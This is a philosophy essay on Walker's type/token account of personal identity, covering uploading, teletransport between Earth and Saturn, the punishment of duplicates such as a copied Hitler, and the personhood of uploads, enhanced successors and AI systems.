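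David Chalmers has tried to defend survival through uploading without appealing to abstract minds. If surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job, he still seems to be Dave after a hundred months. If the whole process instead takes hours, then minutes, then an instant, Dave seems to survive instant uploading too. Goldwater objects that replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not a slow way of faxing it. That seems right, but the slow procedure should still interest Walker's customers. In 2015 Walker allows that a ship can survive the replacement of all its timber at 1 percent a year, because most of its matter carries over from each stage to the next. A brain that surgeons turned into silicon at that rate would pass the same test. The customer might then keep both type and token, a possibility Walker does not consider.

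### Ten years apart

Suppose U-Upload makes two robots, X and Y, from one customer, a shy accountant. X moves to Mars, takes up politics and comes to despise accountants. Y stays at home, becomes religious and writes hymns. After ten years they have forgotten different parts of their shared childhood and agree about almost nothing. Walker has to say whether X and Y are still tokens of one type, and by what rule.

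If tokens of a type must match exactly, X and Y stopped being tokens of the same type within a second of leaving their identical rooms. But the accountant at breakfast did not exactly match the accountant at bedtime either, so under this rule nobody remains a token of the same type for even a day, with or without uploading. A looser rule would require only enough resemblance, but then someone would have to specify how much is enough. Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells. At the far end, the person who wakes up is just like Greta Garbo. A sharp line anywhere in that range would separate two cases that hardly differ.

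Walker's weak psychological theory of 2015 supplies a third rule, on which a chain of overlapping psychology is enough. Each day of X's life overlaps with the next, and the chain leads back to the customer, as Y's does. Both robots are therefore the same individual as the customer, and so the same individual as each other, however far apart they have drifted. ("The same individual" must mean the same type here, or the contradiction in the no-branching argument returns.)

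So the answer is yes, and would still be yes after a thousand years. But a type of this sort is no longer much like a play. All copies of *Hamlet* share a text, whereas X and Y may one day share only their origin. If two theatre companies kept revising *Hamlet* until one had a musical and the other a detective story, few people would say they were performing the same play. A person could plausibly change this much, since a woman of eighty may have little in common with the child she was. But Walker would then be talking about lines of descent, and the *Hamlet* example does not support a theory of those.

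Walker cannot easily go back to exact matching, because in the 2015 essay he says that Evelyn survives even though she wakes on Earth without her memories of the last two hours before the bomb. But the overlap rule changes the stroke case. The academic would keep some of her memories and much of her character after the stroke, so she would remain the same type and the same token, while the replica would be only the same type. She might still choose the replica for its better health, but her type would survive either way, so she would not be giving up her token to save her type.

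### From Saturn to Earth in 35 minutes

Walker applies the overlap theory more ambitiously in a story about twins, Evelyn on Earth and Sara near Saturn. At 2:00 am, scanners begin to record both brains while the sisters are under anaesthetic. The recordings are sent by radio at 2:30 and arrive an hour later. At 6:25, doctors in each place confirm that their patient is still there and doing well. Between 6:30 and 7:00, machines rearrange the molecules of each brain to match the other twin's recording. Evelyn's brain is slightly larger, so the machine near Saturn takes the extra matter from a big meal in Sara's digestive system. At 7:00, the patient on Earth wakes up and says that she is Sara.

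If the doctors and the patient are right, Sara was near Saturn at 6:25 and on Earth at 7:00, so she covered in 35 minutes a distance that takes light an hour. Walker argues that if faster-than-light travel is impossible, either the doctors or the patients are mistaken. He holds that neither group is mistaken, so such travel is possible. He also argues that a wholly physical thing can last only if most of its matter carries over from stage to stage. No matter passed between the twins, so if the doctors and patients are right, persons are not wholly physical. Walker leaves open whether the rest of a person is a soul, an abstract pattern or something else.

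The record speed depends on when the timing starts. Sara's recording travelled at the speed of light, reached Earth at 3:30, and then sat there for three hours. A publisher could radio a pamphlet to Saturn, wait a day, pulp the last copy on Earth and print a new one near Saturn a minute later, but nobody would say that the pamphlet had made the journey in a minute.

On the 2011 account, Sara travels to Earth only in the loose sense in which a fashion travels from Paris to New York. Her old body, the token, never left the space station. Her type has no location, so it cannot go anywhere, although it can have a token in one place and later a token in another. If a type were instead wherever its tokens are, Sara would have been in both places at 7:00 had the machine near Saturn left her brain alone, and there would be no sensible answer to how fast she had gone.

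The conclusion that persons are not wholly physical does not depend on the speed of light, since a slow Teletransporter would support it equally well. According to The New Atlantis, Hopkins objects that people who hope to transfer a mind treat it dualistically, which is inconsistent with materialism. Walker accepts that the two are inconsistent and gives up materialism. But if the non-physical part of a person is a type, he gives up very little. *Hamlet* is not wholly physical in that sense either, and Walker himself said in 2011 that any decent account of plays would also work for persons. Sara's case therefore poses no further problem for a physicalist who can explain how two people read the same play.

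Olson starts from nearly the same principle about matter but concludes that no one can move to a computer by a transfer of information. He argues that a material thing cannot survive losing all its matter at once, which is why nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph, and that people are material things, organisms or perhaps brains, as anyone can see by looking in a mirror. Walker's condition also rules out sending a stone or a shoe, since both are wholly physical. But Walker is more confident that Sara wakes up on Earth than that she is a material thing, while Olson is more confident that she is a material thing. Olson's starting point seems safer, because he can accept everything that happens in Walker's story, including the arrival of someone who thinks and acts exactly as Sara did, and deny only that this person is Sara.

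## What the account implies for punishing duplicates and for successors

On Walker's account, a criminal's replica is the same person-type as the criminal but a different token, so a court that tries the replica for the original's crimes has to decide which kind of sameness matters. Walker used this problem in 2011 to argue against somaticism and in 2020 to argue that one person can become two.

### McCoy and Hatfield

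Walker suggests that if the metaphysical reasons for and against somaticism balance exactly, people may choose between theories of identity by asking which would serve society better as its "public norm", the rule it follows for legal and social purposes. He does not defend this suggestion, because doing so would require a theory of how ethics bears on metaphysics.

Walker imagines that McCoy and Hatfield have invented the first replicating machine and want to kill each other. McCoy accepts the psychological account, and Hatfield is a somaticist. Under somaticist law, McCoy can kill Hatfield and then step into the machine, which destroys his body and builds a replica, whom Walker calls McCoyson. The court must treat McCoyson as someone born after the crime and record a murder-suicide. McCoy expects to wake up as McCoyson, so the law does not deter him. Walker adds that a philosopher looking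 for work could bomb a conference of the American Philosophical Association, enter the replicator before the police arrived, and apply for the vacant jobs.

If the law adopts the psychological account, McCoy knows that his replica will face punishment. Hatfield will not use the machine to escape either, because he thinks it would kill him.

A commenter on gwern's post reverses the example. In this version, Hatfield hates McCoy so much that he will give up his own memory and personality for the chance to kill him. After the murder and the alteration, the man who remains sincerely says that he is nonviolent and doesn't remember hating McCoy. Under a psychological norm, this man is not the killer. But Hatfield was a somaticist and expected to survive the alteration, so from his point of view he has got away with murder. The commenter concludes that the practical argument favours neither side.

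This objection works against a law that makes psychological continuity necessary for guilt. Walker's weak version of the psychological account treats it only as sufficient, so a court could still hold Hatfield because his body continues. In the type/token account, McCoyson is the same type as a killer and the altered Hatfield is the same token, so a law that punished anyone who met either condition would cover both men. Walker does not propose such a law. Courts already convict people who were too drunk to remember what they did, so there is precedent for imprisoning a gentle man for a crime he cannot remember, though it might seem harsh.

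The harder problem is that how a legislature should treat McCoyson to deter crime may have little to do with who he is. The law treats companies as persons because that is useful, not because anyone discovered that they are persons. A somaticist legislature could also deter McCoy in other ways, such as requiring police clearance to use the replicator. Walker considers only cruder policies, such as banning the machine, and points out that a ban would condemn people who will die unless they are replicated. Most of them could still be replicated under a clearance rule.

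### A duplicate of Hitler on trial

In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, Walker argues from punishment again, but this time he defends a view about who committed the crime. Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, sets out the central example in detail. After Hitler has committed his crimes against humanity, Nazi scientists use an alien machine to make an exact duplicate of him. The original later kills himself, and the duplicate stands trial at Nuremberg. His lawyers argue as follows:

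1. A court should punish someone for a crime only if that person is guilty of it.
2. People are guilty of a crime only if they are responsible for it.
3. People are responsible for a crime only if they actually committed it.
4. The original Hitler committed these crimes, and the duplicate is not numerically identical with him.
5. So the duplicate did not commit the crimes, and the court should not punish him.

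The prosecution replies that if the duplicate goes free, crime will rise substantially, perhaps catastrophically. This reply is weak on its own, because the same reasoning could justify punishing an innocent man whenever it would frighten enough criminals. Walker therefore also attacks the defence's inference that the duplicate is not responsible because he is not identical to the original. The two Hitlers are different tokens of one person-type, and Walker holds that type responsible. If he is right, the court can deter future criminals without punishing someone for another person's crime.

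David Lewis's multiple occupancy view supports a conviction on different grounds. It holds that two persons shared one body before the split and both gave the orders. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self‑Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends the view against the charge that it has unacceptable ethical consequences. He says that before a split neither person can pick himself out as "I", and each can only think "we". The view preserves the ordinary principle that only the doer of a deed deserves punishment for it. It also prevents offenders from escaping punishment by dividing, since nobody ceases to exist when the two separate.

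According to Nekhaev, Walker regards multiple occupancy as a real alternative to his own theory but objects that it makes people hard to count. The number of people who signed an order in 1942 would depend on how many duplicates scientists made in 1945. This is odd, but Lewis proposed that for everyday purposes we count people who share a body as one, so a court could probably tolerate the oddity.

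Nekhaev has a different objection to Lewis. When an amoeba divides, both successors share its past, but a machine that builds a duplicate out of new matter seems to start someone new. If so, the second Hitler was not there when the first gave his orders. The objection assumes that a shared past requires shared matter. Lewis would deny this because he links the stages of a person's life by psychological continuity.

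### The jaywalking rule

Walker does not hold the duplicate responsible for everything the original did. In a detail Nekhaev reports, the original Hitler jaywalks the day before the trial. Walker argues that the duplicate is not liable for this, because he already existed by then and did nothing to cause the offence.

The verdict is fair, but it seems to reopen the loophole that worried Walker in 2011. Suppose a man duplicates himself at noon, kills a rival at two, and destroys his own body at three. The duplicate was already a separate person at two and had no part in the killing, so by the jaywalking rule he is innocent. Yet the killer has much the same reason to expect to survive as Evelyn, who scanned herself before she faced the bomb. If he was planning the crime before noon, a prosecutor could charge the duplicate with the planning, since it is part of the duplicate's past too. But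 someone who made duplicates routinely and killed on impulse would leave behind a continuer who could not be charged with anything. Walker would have to punish this continuer for a murder that happened after the two had separated, or accept that his theory lets some killers escape. Accepting that would weaken his deterrence argument against somaticism.

### How guilt could pass through a type

Nekhaev agrees that the court should convict the duplicate but thinks Walker gives the wrong reason. A person-type causes nothing because it is abstract, so it is strange to hold one responsible for starting a war. Nekhaev considers two ways the person-type might still connect the duplicate with the crimes.

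Guilt cannot belong to a type by definition. If it did, every token of Hitler in every possible world would be responsible for crimes against humanity, which is absurd for a Hitler who had spent his life painting in a peaceful Europe.

The other possibility is that the original passes his guilt up to the type and the type passes it down to the duplicate. Nekhaev finds both halves of this journey mysterious. People sometimes credit a type with what one token did, as when they say that man first walked on the Moon in 1969. But nobody apart from Neil Armstrong takes responsibility for that first step on the grounds of being human too. The jaywalking rule makes the downward half harder still to understand, because the type must pass on one offence and hold back another. Nekhaev varies the case, giving the verdicts he expects from Walker:

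- The duplicate dies soon after the original jaywalks, so the original makes another. The new duplicate is liable for the crimes against humanity and for the jaywalking.
- An army truck nearly hits the original as he jaywalks, and he orders a spare. He is not available for copying, so the scientists copy the existing duplicate. The spare is liable for the crimes against humanity but not for the jaywalking.
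- Seconds after the original jaywalks, lightning strikes a tree near his bunker, and its molecules happen to form an exact copy of him. This copy is liable for nothing.

If all these copies are tokens of the same type, their type cannot explain why their liabilities differ. Walker explains the jaywalking verdict by causal history, but as Nekhaev points out, causal history connects one token with another without involving a type.

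A rule about descent would give all three verdicts. Under this rule, a copy is responsible for a deed if it comes from the doer, directly or through other copies, by a causal chain that starts after the deed. The spare comes from a duplicate who had separated from the original before the jaywalking. The lightning copy remembers giving the orders, but it comes from a tree. Walker could adopt this rule, but he would have to add a causal condition to his 2015 theory, which requires only overlapping psychology.

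Nekhaev could fairly ask what purpose the type would then serve. In his example, F. Scott Fitzgerald revises his own copy of *The Great Gatsby* after a friend has copied it, and someone else then copies the friend's unrevised version. If every revision ends a token's membership in the type, the duplicate stops being a token of Hitler as soon as the original does something as minor as jaywalking. If revisions make no difference, a token inherits nothing from the type except membership in it, and a court would learn more by tracing who was copied from whom.

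Walker might say that the type explains why McCoyson is responsible for McCoy's crimes while McCoy's son is not, though both descend from him. But psychological continuity, which holds between tokens, explains this too. The objection therefore seems to succeed against the type/token theory of guilt, even if Walker's verdicts are mostly right.

### Guilt without identity

Nekhaev offers two other grounds for convicting the duplicate. The first is that, beyond reasonable doubt, the duplicate would have committed the same crimes in the original's place. But this argument would justify punishing too many people. If the original jaywalked, then the duplicate, the lightning copy and any stranger with the same habits would all deserve a fine, because they would have jaywalked in his place too.

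His second ground comes from agency law, which covers cases where one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. If a gardener poisons a neighbour's goat with his employer's tacit consent, the employer shares the blame and must compensate the neighbour. Nekhaev treats the original Hitler as the agent and the duplicate as the principal, whose interests the crimes served. He then separates four kinds of responsibility. Only the original committed the crimes. Both Hitlers deserve blame, because they share the same hatreds and ambitions, and both deserve punishment. The duty to compensate the victims falls on the German people, since no individual could repay so much harm.

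Separating these four questions is useful, but the duplicate is an odd principal because he never appointed anyone. Nekhaev replies that a principal need not control or authorise what the agent does. But without those conditions, it is unclear why someone who happens to benefit from a crime, such as the innocent heir of a murdered aunt, would not be guilty too. Nekhaev also needs to show that the duplicate had a guilty mind, since a principal may not share the agent's intentions. If an estate agent who likes red houses buys one for a client who does not care about the colour, the client has bought a red house without intending to buy a red one. Nekhaev answers that the duplicate has exactly the original's mind and so shares his intentions. But this answer relies on psychological sameness to convict the duplicate, although Nekhaev had said that responsibility under agency law does not depend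 on psychological continuity.

Two other commentators also think the court does not need types. Kochnev (2023), in *Punish no clone*, raises difficulties about how artworks and persons could last through time if they are types, and proposes an alternative based on Parfit's ideas. Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, calls Walker's approach untenable and argues that the standard theory can already analyse branching and responsibility.

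A supporter of the standard theory could deny that punishment requires numerical identity. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer 2014) describes a case that makes this attractive. A repentant murderer has a bicycle accident, and surgeons put the two halves of his brain into two new bodies. If only the left half had survived, its owner would have been the murderer and would have deserved punishment. It is hard to believe that he deserves less because someone else wakes up a hundred miles away with the right half. So both deserve punishment, whether or not either is identical with the murderer. A supporter who accepts this can reject branching and still convict the duplicate Hitler. Walker's claim that theories without branching are in serious trouble over punishment depends on the third step of the defence's argument, which his opponents can reject.

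Pummer's argument has the awkward implication that if the murderer deserved twenty years, the two survivors together deserve forty. *There’s No Need to Rethink Desert*, a reply to Pummer, accepts that each survivor deserves the full sentence but argues that both sentences are for one act. Suppose that Angela, who deserves twenty years, divides into a million people, who then all fuse with Barbara, who deserves fifteen. The resulting person should be punished for two crimes, not a million and one.

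Punishing duplicates is a particular difficulty for Walker because he assigns guilt to a single type. If a court punishes one token of Hitler, another could argue that the person who committed the crimes has already been punished. Walker can answer that every token deserves the full penalty, but he would then be treating guilt as belonging to each token separately rather than to the type.

### Uploads and enhanced successors

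The abstract of *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* mentions uploads as well as molecule-for-molecule copies, so the duplicate on trial could be a robot. Walker's rejection of substratism bears on the robot's rights as well as its duties. He takes the term "substratism" from his own 2006 paper, which concerned AIs that people would make to serve them.

A manufacturer might defend such machines by saying that they enjoy their work. One way to test this defence is to imagine a human being with the same mind. If it would be wrong to engineer a human who wanted only to look after other people's children, the manufacturer could not excuse building a robot nanny with the same mind by pointing out that she is made of silicon. The test applies only if the nanny has a mind, and it does not show that engineering the human would be wrong, since someone who loves serving may be as happy as someone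 who loves chess.

Uploads might not stay like the people they came from. Walker mentions Anders Sandberg's calculations about computers the size of Jupiter, and thinks such a brain would surpass human minds by more than humans surpass a laboratory rat. He says people who upload may be "on their way to godhood". This raises the worry that radical enhancement ends the person it was supposed to benefit, which Walker had answered in a 2008 paper.

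Under the overlap theory of 2015, an upload that adds a little memory each year remains the same person-type, however large its mind becomes. Sudden enhancement is harder to judge. An upload that became a Jupiter-sized brain overnight might keep every memory and desire it had the day before, so the overlap would be complete as a share of the earlier human mind but close to nothing as a share of the new one. Walker compares this to turning a rat into a professor who remembers running through a maze. Few people would feel sure that the rat had survived.

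Nekhaev holds that blame fades as a wrongdoer's psychology changes, while guilt remains until someone has served the punishment. On that view, an enhanced upload might still have to serve a prison term for a murder it committed as a human, though nobody could sensibly resent it any longer. The upload would also still be guilty under the descent rule.

Walker's account implies, though he does not draw this conclusion, that an AI built from scratch begins a new person-type, if it is a person at all. Unlike an upload, it has no chain of memories and intentions leading back to a particular human. If uploads replaced humanity, the people who had uploaded would continue as types, but no one would survive replacement by newly designed AIs, however much the AIs resembled humans. Training an AI on human writing would not change this, because picking up beliefs and turns of phrase from millions of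 people does not make it a continuation of any one of them.

This does not imply that these AIs would matter less than uploads. Children also begin new person-types, and nobody values them less for that. If an AI had the same capacities as an upload, then by Walker's objection to substratism it would be wrong to treat it as inferior because it was made of silicon, and its lack of a human past is not obviously a better reason. But Walker could not tell people now alive that they would survive through such AIs. The distinction also matters for his separate claim that enhanced successors could avert extinction, because a civilisation might survive through successors who continue none of its members.

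Engineers can already run many copies of one trained model at once. If such a model were a person, then under the jaywalking rule each copy would be responsible for what the model did before the copying, but not for what the other copies did afterwards.
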